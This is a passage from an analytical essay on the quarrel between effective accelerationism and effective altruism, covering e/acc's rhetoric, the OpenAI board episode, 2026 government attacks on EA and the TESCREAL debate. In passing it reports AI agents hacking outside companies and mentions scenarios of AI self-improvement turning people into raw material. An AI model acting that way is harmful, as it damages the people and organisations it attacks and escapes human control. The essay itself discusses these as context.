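The founders of e/acc used "hall monitor" for people who enjoy petty authority, including regulators and company managers as well as effective altruists. In American schools, a hall monitor checks that students in the corridors have permission to be out of class.

Other remarks in the chat were about weakness. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, said that people without discipline in their own lives want a world government to provide it: "They want a daddy in control." Bayeslord called effective altruism a form of Protestant guilt. Andreessen brought up "slave morality", Friedrich Nietzsche's term for an ethics in which the weak turn humility and pity into virtues.

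Nobody in the chat offered evidence for these diagnoses, and they wouldn't settle much even if they were true. A frightened or bossy person can still be right about a danger. A critic could likewise say that Verdon plays down the risks because he sells AI hardware, but that wouldn't show how large the risks are. Motives matter more when someone asks for power. If AI safety advocates propose an agency to license AI models, it is reasonable to ask who would run it and who would profit.

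Verdon now accuses some opponents of fear and others of ambition. On Manifold, he agreed with Hsu that most doomers mean well. He said the problem was probably not the people at the conference he and Hsu were attending but "their bosses or their boss's boss". He compared such people to parasites that hijack the body's immune response, saying they exploit their followers' wish to help others. He exempted Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He thought Amodei was a good person who trusted people too easily and might lose his company to someone worse.

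Andreessen had divided his opponents in much the same way in an essay of June 2023. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, who both favoured bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. This theory is more plausible than the idea that everyone who fears AI wants control, and people can check it against particular rules. A licence that cost $10 million would barely affect the largest AI companies but could ruin a start-up, so the large companies' support for it would deserve suspicion. A rule that applied only to the largest companies would be harder to explain as a scheme of theirs.

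### A weapon of positivity

Beff described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He thought of ideas as competing to spread from one mind to another, and he wanted his to outpace the pessimism he saw among his friends. He recalled a "doomer rabbit hole" that had left him nihilistic until he found a way out through physics. He also said he had heard of friends who killed themselves, so the positivity was partly a remedy for people he knew.

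Effective altruists and rationalists tend to argue in long posts full of caveats and probability estimates, and they expect critics to do the same. In the summer of 2022, while e/acc was getting started, the EA Forum was running a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. Bayeslord didn't want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals". He and Beff published their principles and trusted sympathetic readers to work out the rest. Unstated premises are hard to refute, and Bayeslord said that being hard to read had reduced their "attack surface", a computer security term for the places where an intruder could get in.

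Bayeslord said they had been vague "unintentionally", because they were busy, so he may have realised only afterwards that the habit was a good tactic. The founders' notes of July 2022 contain plenty of argument, and in March 2023 they discussed AI safety at length with Nathan Labenz in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), including transhumanism and the differences between e/acc and EA. But they mostly avoided written, point-by-point replies, which an opponent can quote and check.

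The vagueness helped e/acc grow, but it also made membership mean less. Someone who wanted cheaper nuclear power and someone who looked forward to machines replacing humanity could both add "e/acc" to their names without finding out they disagreed.

By 2026 Verdon was open about the tactics. He told Manifold that Twitter's algorithm used to reward both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushed opinions on any subject to two extremes. AI safety was already at one extreme, and he took the "antipodal point", though his own opinions might lie somewhere in between. He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character". Nuanced posts took him a long time to write and few people read them, whereas he could publish a hundred short ones in a day. He saw this as a war for "real estate in people's minds" because he believes policy follows opinion.

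If Beff was partly a character, his posts are a poor guide to how far Verdon disagrees with effective altruists. Some of the founders' differences with EA were only in tone. They were confident where effective altruists hedged, and they told people to feel proud of what they built instead of guilty about what they hadn't given away. Writing this way doesn't require a particular view of AI. An effective altruist could advertise bednets with cheerful memes, and Nick Land argued for acceleration in the style of a horror story. Bayeslord mocked "apocalyptoids" but supported reliability engineering, so on that subject he was closer to his opponents than he sounded.

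E/acc's reversals of EA doctrine on goals, markets and delay don't depend on the tone of its posts. In the chat, Bayeslord complained that EA made people feel they had to be "subjugated to altruism", and added, "it's not fun. I don't want to live that way." This is partly a remark about EA's mood, but it is also an answer to Singer, whose principle applies to people whether or not they enjoy following it. It is a weaker answer to MacAskill and Pummer, whose definition of EA doesn't require anyone to give so much that it hurts.

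### How effective altruists took it

Relations in person were friendlier than the posts suggest. Beff said in 2023 that supporters of e/acc and effective altruists met at parties and had interesting conversations. Andreessen, who was more worried, asked what might make the dispute violent and brought up Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. Andreessen said he had been an obvious target as a young man in the technology industry and had not opened physical mail since. He thought people who literally believed the world was about to end would do anything to stop it.

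Fearing AI doesn't imply supporting violence. Effective altruists, by MacAskill and Pummer's definition, try to do good without breaking moral constraints, and someone who feared AI could also expect violence to discredit the cause. Bayeslord thought Kaczynski's ideology was similar to the doomers', but Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society, whereas many AI safety researchers work for AI companies. Bayeslord also said that some people had accused e/acc of violent inclinations, and he disavowed "any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc".

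Some effective altruists were angry. One, who thought the name e/acc mocked people like themselves, wrote a long reply dividing e/acc's supporters into two groups. The writer refused to argue with those who would accept humanity's replacement by machines, but thought the merely optimistic ones deserved an answer. The optimists point out that technology has improved almost every measure of human health and welfare so far, and want strong evidence before treating AI as an exception.

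The writer answered that technology has mostly been good for those who had it, but much worse for animals on factory farms and for peoples conquered by better-armed colonisers. Humans would be in their position if machines became far more capable. The writer conceded that other technologies may soon threaten humanity too, and that a well-designed superintelligence might be the best protection against them. But to argue for acceleration on those grounds, accelerationists would have to name a danger as serious as AI that is likely to arrive before superintelligence would have arrived anyway. This was the kind of reply that bayeslord had said he had no time to write.

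Verdon recorded the Manifold interview in Berkeley at Manifest, a conference that attracts many rationalists. John Greer, who was filming for a documentary, told him that someone there had objected to giving him a platform and people treated him like an "info hazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading. Verdon said he often hears from former doomers who had been depressed and have since started companies. Both accounts are anecdotes, and people Verdon has cheered up are more likely to write to him than people he did not affect or made angrier.

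### The OpenAI board and the two camps

The quarrel reached a much larger audience in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Many journalists presented the dismissal as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. They had some grounds for this, since two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy.

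The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, neither of whom was a prominent effective altruist. The board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion matches what the old board said at the time.

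Altman was an odd champion for e/acc too. Six months earlier, he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless he returned, but they had reasons other than support for acceleration. Many were loyal to him, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

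### From investors to the government

Technology investors took the opposition to AI safety into party politics. In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced that they would support Donald Trump for president. They objected to the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency and AI, and to a proposed tax on gains from unsold shares. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, had hosted a fundraiser for Trump the month before. Investors had a financial reason to oppose the tax, whether or not they accepted e/acc's thermodynamic theory.

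After Trump won, Sacks became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as the bootlegger theory claims.

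That November, Sacks criticised effective altruists specifically. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that EA billionaires had funded with $1 billion. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

Sacks was right that EA depended on very few donors. But Bankman-Fried's fortune had disappeared three years before Sacks wrote, and rich donors can fund a cause that many people already support. Many people distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or privacy, and they could do so without having heard of EA.

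The Trump administration didn't consistently dismiss the risks. In May 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI.

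### September 2026

The attack on EA by name came after a week of warnings. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. AI agents had hacked outside companies, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those calling for slower development. Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks then suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

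On 14 September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes how Trump grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Trump telephoned the *All-In* conference in Los Angeles the same day. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

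Other officials targeted effective altruism. A Department of War account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

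The following week a memo about EA circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House, wrote that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei as one of the people behind their network. The author accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and hypothetical future people and possible machine minds over living Americans. The author also brought up abortion and veganism, but didn't directly connect Amodei with either.

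The memo exaggerated Amodei's place in EA, which goes back to Ord and MacAskill at Oxford. But Anthropic does have connections to the movement. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. Scribner notes that many of the company's early staff and funders also had ties to EA.

The line about foreigners is partly fair. Many effective altruists send their money abroad, and a voter who thinks Americans should come first has a real disagreement with them. But they give abroad because they find that a dollar usually does more good in a poorer country, not because they value foreigners more than citizens.

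The people the memo's author attacked had mostly replied earlier. In 2025, Daniela Amodei said of the label "effective altruist", "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member, and has also publicised AI's benefits. These answers address who belongs to EA but leave open whether its ideas influenced Anthropic. Someone can also be right to worry about AI whatever movement they belong to.

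The campaign may not have persuaded many people. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. But the attacks and the warnings came at almost the same time, so the warnings could explain the growth. According to Basu, staff at AI companies feared that anyone who talked about catastrophic risk would now sound like an opponent of Trump.

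### Did e/acc take part?

Basu calls Trump an "AI accelerationist" in the loose sense of someone who wants AI to advance quickly. Similar wording isn't good evidence of a connection. Beff talked about a "decel psyop" in 2023 and the *All-In* hosts used "psyop" three years later, but the word is common slang online.

Andreessen is the clearest link between e/acc and the government. He had honoured both founders in his manifesto, and by September he sat on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chaired. He is also connected to paid publicity. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) reports that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles that favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One openly labelled advertisement mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen,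 Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

This evidence concerns an industry campaign and doesn't show that Andreessen wrote or commissioned the government's posts. He also may not count as e/acc. In the 2023 chat he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure whether he was fully an effective accelerationist.

Verdon's sympathies are easier to establish. He told Manifold in July 2026 that he was "aligned with the current admin" and liked its AI policy so far, which he saw as leaning towards deregulation. He also said of the struggle over AI regulation, "we won, right? At least for now." But he said this two months before the September campaign, and his approval of the government doesn't show that he worked on its publicity. Neither Scribner's article on the slogans nor Curi and Caputo's on the memo mentions him or bayeslord, so any part they played remains unproven.

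Verdon's claim of victory is also hard to test. He may have made it easier for engineers to say in public that they weren't afraid of AI, and that could have helped politicians who wanted fewer rules. Basu credits Trump's original AI policy to Sacks, who based it on the premise that China was a greater threat than any catastrophe AI might cause.

### Does the opposition need e/acc's philosophy?

The government had its own reasons to attack effective altruists, none of which depended on e/acc's appeals to Fisher's theorem or the Kardashev scale. Forlini lists the race with China, the wish to avoid regulation, and the fear that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. The Pentagon had also quarrelled with Anthropic over a contract worth roughly $200 million. According to Fortune (2026), Michael and other officials insisted in those talks that the military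 be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Partisanship also played a part. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many Democrats.

People can also dislike EA without any of these motives. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". And some of Trump's most loyal supporters want more control of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, so some of Trump's allies suspect it is a front for wealthy donors. Even so, the signatures show that someone can put America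 first and still want what e/acc's supporters would call deceleration.

Musk is even harder to label. In July Verdon praised him for preaching "straight up e/acc gospel" in his plans for satellites that would gather the Sun's energy. Two months later Musk was among those calling for slower AI development. By the founders' definition that made him a decel, although he builds rockets and cars and wants to settle Mars.

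Verdon's philosophy even conflicts with the government's campaign. Trump offered himself as the only guardrail on AI, but Verdon told Manifold that governments were "the last people I want in charge of AI". He wants Americans to have a right to own AI hardware, modelled on the constitutional right to bear arms, so that no central authority can decide what people may think.

Verdon's views conflict just as sharply with the memo, whose author accused effective altruists of caring more about possible machine minds than about Americans. Verdon would enjoy the joke about shrimp, since he has called effective altruists' interest in shrimp farms a "strange obsession". But he also wants a morality that applies to minds made of any material, and he asked how human culture could help machines to persist. A voter alarmed by effective altruists' alleged concern for machine minds would have at least as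 much reason to be alarmed by Verdon.

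## The argument that both movements hold one ideology

Verdon and many longtermists look forward to minds that don't depend on biology, though he mocks their interest in shrimp. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks agreements like this matter much more than the quarrel. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Torres argued in Truthdig that accelerationists and doomers hold variants of one ideology. The writer Cory Doctorow (2023) had complained a little earlier, in *The real AI fight*, that the two camps were "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid".

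### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call this ideology TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Three of these are new here:

- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More founded it around 1990, and its members expected free markets to deliver longer lives and better minds. Their official reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.
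- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will fairly soon create an intelligence greater than their own. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts the date at 2045.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel gave it, is the hope that people will spread through space and rebuild whole galaxies.

In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres told the podcast host Paris Marx that transhumanism is the backbone of the bundle and that the next three movements are versions of it. Their members also knew each other; Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropians' mailing list. Goertzel later popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". An earlier Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, also traced AI's boosters and doomers to this common origin.

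Gebru and Torres published a longer version as an academic paper in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper, which traces the values behind the race to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. The comparison with e/acc doesn't depend on the eugenics claim.

Torres doesn't number the steps of the comparison, but it has four premises:

1. E/acc and longtermism have common ancestors, above all transhumanism, Extropianism and cosmism.
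2. Their supporters share a vocabulary, including "effective", "impact", "altruism" and "the light of consciousness".
3. They want the same future, a vast civilisation spread across space.
4. Their main disagreement is about how dangerous AGI is.

Torres concludes that the quarrel is a "family dispute" and imagines a map of ideologies five feet square. On it, e/acc and EA would be about an inch apart, and from five steps back they would seem to be in the same place. Both would be about three feet from AI ethics, whose researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Torres wouldn't add e/acc to the acronym TESCREAL, seeing it as a variant of the whole bundle, like doomerism.

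### Which effective altruists?

Torres includes "EA" on the map but says in the same article that "longtermism" would be more accurate, since many effective altruists have little interest in AGI. Torres told Marx that some of them think longtermism is "nuts". Respondents to the 2024 survey wanted most of the movement's resources to go to people in the near term and to animals. Donors to those causes don't need a view about galaxies, so the argument doesn't apply to them even if all four premises are true.

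Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, compares EA to the hippies in an interview with Shreeda Segan, *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*. He describes it as a cultural movement whose members needn't agree on anything, and he considers the wing that funds malaria bednets and the wing focused on AI risk almost diametrically opposed.

Torres answers that most of EA's leaders and grant-makers have moved towards longtermism. That is a good reason to examine longtermism when asking how EA's institutions use their influence over AI. But Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that large effective altruist funders still support both kinds of work. Brennan compares these funders to people in an orchard who pick the easy apples from many trees instead of stripping the tree that has the most.

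### Common ancestors

The best evidence that the two movements have common ancestors is Yudkowsky's career. His Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose mission, according to Torres, was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Shear calls Yudkowsky "the original e/acc", because in 2001 he was telling the Extropians that they had to build a machine god to improve the world. Yudkowsky later concluded that it would probably kill everyone, but he kept most of his other hopes. Shear says he has watched e/acc supporters go through the same change.

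On e/acc's side, Verdon told Andreessen in the audio chat on diyhpl.us that he used to have a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". Torres also quotes him saying that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, and cites the name of his company, Extropic.

The company's name is weaker evidence than it looks. The Extropians popularised the word "extropy" but, as Torres acknowledges, didn't invent it. The word suggests the opposite of entropy, and Extropic is trying to build computers that make use of thermodynamics, so an engineer who had never heard of the Extropians might have picked the same name.

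Giulio Prisco has identified as an extropian since the 1990s, and in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) describes getting "similar vibes" from e/acc. Prisco looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none. Land's readers in the older accelerationist scene had dismissed e/acc as a rebranding, so at least one extropian was quicker than they were to recognise it as a related movement. Torres told Marx that Verdon apparently didn't know Land's work until he started writing the manifesto. If so, transhumanism may have influenced Verdon before accelerationism did, even though e/acc took its name from the latter.

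However, movements with common ancestors can hold different beliefs. EA also descends from Singer's argument about the drowning child, which did not come from the Extropians. A person's background can also be a poor guide to their present beliefs. Torres now opposes the TESCREAL movement, but recalls in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) being an active member from 2009 to 2019.

### Shared words

Some of the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared ideology, because e/acc began partly as a joke about EA. A parody of a name has to borrow from it, so the founders would have used the word "effective" whether or not they agreed with effective altruists about anything.

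Verdon's use of "impact" is better evidence, since he applied it to his own life. In AlphaGrowth's audio chat *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he said that since he was seven or eight he had followed a plan to learn how the universe works, find the technologies or actions that would have "maximum impact" on the growth of civilisation, and then work on them. He started e/acc partly to spread this way of thinking, and had coached young entrepreneurs in it. The method resembles the careers advice given by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. Verdon wasn't trying to sound like an effective altruist, since he placed them on the "authoritarian left" in the same conversation.

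One of Prisco's readers, who preferred virtue ethics, suggested that someone who wasn't a utilitarian might have a reason to avoid the e/acc label. This fits Torres's observation that e/acc's supporters and longtermists both think the ultimate goal is to maximise something.

Torres compares Verdon's line about spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars with Elon Musk's wish to "maintain" it. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but Torres told Marx that Musk wanted to settle space anyway and found a moral justification for it in longtermism. Swarthy's first newsletter on e/acc had also quoted Musk, so both movements may have got the phrase from him, and it doesn't show that e/acc took it from effective altruists. Bostrom's fear of a future run by unconscious machines is a better sign that longtermists and Verdon care about the same thing.

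Other words also change meaning from one movement to the other. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a time when people merge with AI and progress becomes too fast to follow. E/acc's "technocapital singularity" is the limit that civilisation approaches as it extracts free energy on ever larger scales. "Altruism" changes too, since Verdon's "emergent altruism" does not require good intentions.

Longtermists and Verdon may not mean the same thing by "existential catastrophe". Both would use the term for a permanent end to technological progress. But if AI killed everyone and left behind a thriving society of conscious machines, most longtermists who work on AI safety would probably call that an existential catastrophe too. Verdon speaks of risk to "life itself", so by his definition it might not be one.

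### A vast civilisation

The movements' goals overlap most clearly on space settlement. Torres quotes MacAskill's "moral case for space settlement" and sets it beside a list in which Verdon and his colleagues call for interstellar transport. Both movements also want more people. E/acc's list includes policies to increase the population, and MacAskill worries that the population will shrink.

Verdon said in a 2023 interview that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". His statement is useful evidence because he had spent a year mocking EA and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the likeness. But the reason he gave was that both "care about civilization and the benefit of all", a description broad enough to fit the Red Cross too. He added that the two were optimising for different things.

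Torres regards the difference between energy and welfare as goals as slight, since using more energy may be the best way to produce whatever longtermists value. That could be true for a long time. A poor country that builds power stations, for example, usually improves its people's lives too. But a galaxy of unconscious machines could use a great deal of energy and have no welfare at all. E/acc's founders wouldn't want that galaxy either, so their hopes are closer to those of longtermists than their thermodynamic theory is.

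Torres also writes that the two visions of the future are indistinguishable "in practice". That may be true of the long-term future the movements hope for, but they want opposite things in the next few years. If longtermists are right about AI, rushing its development could prevent anyone from reaching that future.

### Acceleration with an exception

Shear's remark that he was e/acc about everything except human-level AI is the best-known statement supporting Torres's fourth premise. Waite (2023), in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, reproduces the post, in which Shear also called himself a doomer. Shear wrote it in August 2023 in reply to a Twitter user who had called the fear of AGI primitive. In a follow-up that appears in VICE's *‘I’m a Doomer’*, he compared AGI to a pit of spikes that people must avoid on the way to progress. He thought that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should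 slow to 1 or 2.

Someone asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that, when he last checked, the term for that was "doomer".

These remarks show that two people on the safety side saw themselves as supporters of technology in general, but not that either man accepted e/acc's doctrines. Bensinger was joking, and Shear was probably using the label loosely in his August post to mean enthusiasm for progress, since four months earlier he had called e/acc "the movement that rejects reality".

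Torres attributes the disagreement about risk partly to different expectations of how AI will develop. Greater intelligence would probably help an AI system achieve any goal, so a sufficiently capable system might improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and become far more intelligent than people within weeks or even minutes. Torres told Marx that many e/acc supporters find this scenario implausible and so reject arguments for doom that depend on it.

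Shear told Segan that EA and the original e/acc agree that AI will pass human intelligence and keep improving, and that it might turn everyone into raw material. In his view, they disagree only about whether that would be bad, and e/acc approves of it. Torres, by contrast, describes accelerationists as not expecting AI to kill everyone.

Torres and Shear can't both be describing the same people. Verdon puts the risk at zero or nearly zero, which fits Torres's description. Waite found both kinds of accelerationist but described those who would accept humanity's replacement as much rarer. If Shear is right about some accelerationists, their beliefs about AI are close to Yudkowsky's, but they disagree with him about whether everyone's death would be bad, and it would be odd to call that a small disagreement.

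Another test of the fourth premise is to imagine that people changed their estimates of the risk. If Bostrom became certain that AI was safe, his argument about the harm of delay would give him a strong reason to want it soon. If Verdon came to believe that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, he might still oppose regulation. He thinks a central authority would abuse its power over AI, and in the 2024 chat he asked who would keep that authority in check. He also argued there that trade gives everyone a reason to cooperate, so people already live safely among corporations, which he considers smarter than any individual.

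The dispute over who should steer is partly separate from the dispute over risk. Torres seems to recognise this, and once told Marx that the main disagreement was about the role of government. Bostrom thinks markets do too little to prevent existential catastrophes because everyone benefits from prevention, whether or not they pay for it. Verdon could agree and still expect governments to do worse than markets.

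### Distances on the map

Shear has drawn a grid of four boxes. One axis is how much AI will matter, and the other is whether people should speed up or slow down.

| | Go fast | Slow down or regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will change everything** | The original e/acc | Effective altruists who fear AI |
| **AI is one more technology** | Techno-optimists | Critics of large technology companies |

Shear thinks e/acc and EA disagree with techno-optimists much more than with each other. Techno-optimists look like e/acc's allies only because both groups recommend the same policy. He counts Andreessen as a techno-optimist, which is debatable given how many lives Andreessen expects AI to save.

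Distances on the grid also depend on how much weight each question gets. If both count equally, effective altruists who fear AI are as close to the critics of technology companies, a group that would include many AI ethics researchers, as they are to e/acc. To get the distances of one inch and three feet on Torres's map, beliefs about AI's importance would have to count 36 times as much as opinions about what to do.

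Torres didn't mean the distances as measurements and could fairly add other questions on which longtermists and e/acc's supporters agree, such as space settlement and economic growth. But they differ on others. Torres told Marx that effective altruists lean left, according to their own surveys, while e/acc leans right. And a legislator voting on a bill to license AI models would care mostly about the columns of Shear's grid.

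Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants a ban. On AI policy, Torres and Yudkowsky would therefore be closer to each other than either is to Verdon.

Torres objects when accelerationists group people in this way. Torres told Marx that "decel" can cover both Gebru and Yudkowsky, although they belong to "radically different groups". The two do have very different reasons for wanting AI companies to be careful. But Verdon could make the same objection to being grouped with Yudkowsky, since they have very different plans for AI despite sharing some hopes about space.

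### A debate's premises and a person's beliefs

Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have a lot in common. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Both also think that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Outsiders will struggle to follow the argument if they don't know these assumptions, and Brennan thinks the idea of TESCREAL is most useful for pointing them out.

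Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to elect their leaders, to be free to criticise them and to live under the same laws. Someone explaining American politics to the peasant would call this "liberal democracy". The peasant would then have a correct explanation, but still wouldn't know why the parties fight over taxes or which of them to support.

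Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can be convinced that AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or to settle other planets. Brennan says Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all.

The analogy supports Torres's argument more than Brennan may have wanted. Liberal democracy is an ideology, and a monarchist would be right to say that both American parties traditionally accept it. Torres is similarly outside Silicon Valley's shared assumptions and can see what insiders take for granted.

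However, the debate about AI depends on only some of the assumptions on Brennan's list. A parent who thinks that AI may kill her children in ten years has to believe that very capable AI is possible and could arrive soon, but she doesn't need an opinion about settling space. Neither does someone who wants faster AI because it might cure his cancer. The hope for a civilisation across the galaxies is closer to what Torres means by an ideology. E/acc's founders and prominent longtermists share that hope, but many people who agree with them about AI policy don't have to.

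Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper allows for some differences in belief. In its simplified guide to the paper, the organisation Globaia notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't realise how close they are to these ideologies. The paper is about the ideas behind the race to build AGI, and a claim about those ideas is easier to defend than one about what each effective altruist thinks.

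### Torres's later writing

Torres still describes a single movement. In a November 2026 article, Torres complained that journalists kept giving a platform to people in "the TESCREAL movement", and named Bostrom, Jacob Coxon and two other people who have warned about AI. Torres also connected the movement to what Torres calls "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism", the view that machines should replace humanity.

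In 2023 Torres considered doomers and accelerationists equally dangerous. Torres told Marx that doomers might justify military strikes that could start a nuclear war, while accelerationists ignored the people AI was already harming. Torres's criticism of the safety side is particularly harsh in the 2026 articles. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls EA "a dangerous cult" and warns that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring it billions of dollars. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres says AI risk drew attention that September because of an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks" to publicise Coxon's resignation.

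Sacks had made a similar accusation from the opposite side of politics. But campaigners of every kind help colleagues get into the newspapers, and doing so isn't sinister. It is also poor evidence of whether longtermists agree with e/acc, since e/acc's supporters had no reason to help spread Coxon's warning.

After the midterm elections, Torres's *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) described plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence young progressives in Congress. Those legislators will have to decide whether to support safety rules that longtermists also want. If they treat the TESCREAL bundle as a single opponent, they may reject a rule because longtermists support it.

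### The charge that both excuse business as usual

Molly White, writing in Citation Needed, also groups the two movements together. She says that both give a "thin philosophical veneer" to the technology industry's old impulses, above all the wish to make money without interference. Unlike Torres, whose claim is about what people believe, White is describing what their beliefs allow them to do. Her argument could hold even if the two philosophies had nothing in common, since both could still be used to excuse the same behaviour.

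White argues that a follower of either philosophy could justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a well-paid job at a weapons company and promise to donate the salary, or hire a cleaner because an hour of their own work is worth so much to charity. An effective accelerationist can dismiss any safety rule because the technology it delays might save lives. She asks which billionaires have adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that they shouldn't be so rich.

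White overstates how permissive EA is. EA's definition includes moral constraints, and Brennan notes that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Sam Bankman-Fried claimed to be an effective altruist and still committed an enormous fraud. But people have used all kinds of philosophies to excuse fraud, so critics of EA would have to show that it makes fraud more likely.

White concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. These altruists are a problem for her argument but not for Torres's, because people can hold an ideology sincerely. Torres's argument, unlike White's, would be weaker if it turned out that Verdon had never heard of the Extropians.

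Effective altruists' calls to slow AI down are harder for White to explain. She says they still want companies to develop AI eventually, which is true of many of them. But an investor looking for an excuse to build AI quickly would have little use for a philosophy whose followers keep asking for a pause. The philosophy might appeal more to the owner of a company already ahead, if the pause applied mainly to competitors.

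## Whether hostility between the movements disproves the shared ideology

On Torres's map, effective altruism (EA) and e/acc are about an inch apart. Yet people in the two movements have spent years mocking each other and trying to defeat each other's plans, which suggests a simple argument against the single-ideology reading:

1. The founders of e/acc formed their movement by rejecting EA.
2. They give contrary answers to its central questions: what to maximise, who should steer and which risk matters most.
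3. Followers of the two movements want things that rule each other out, such as pausing AI and speeding it up.

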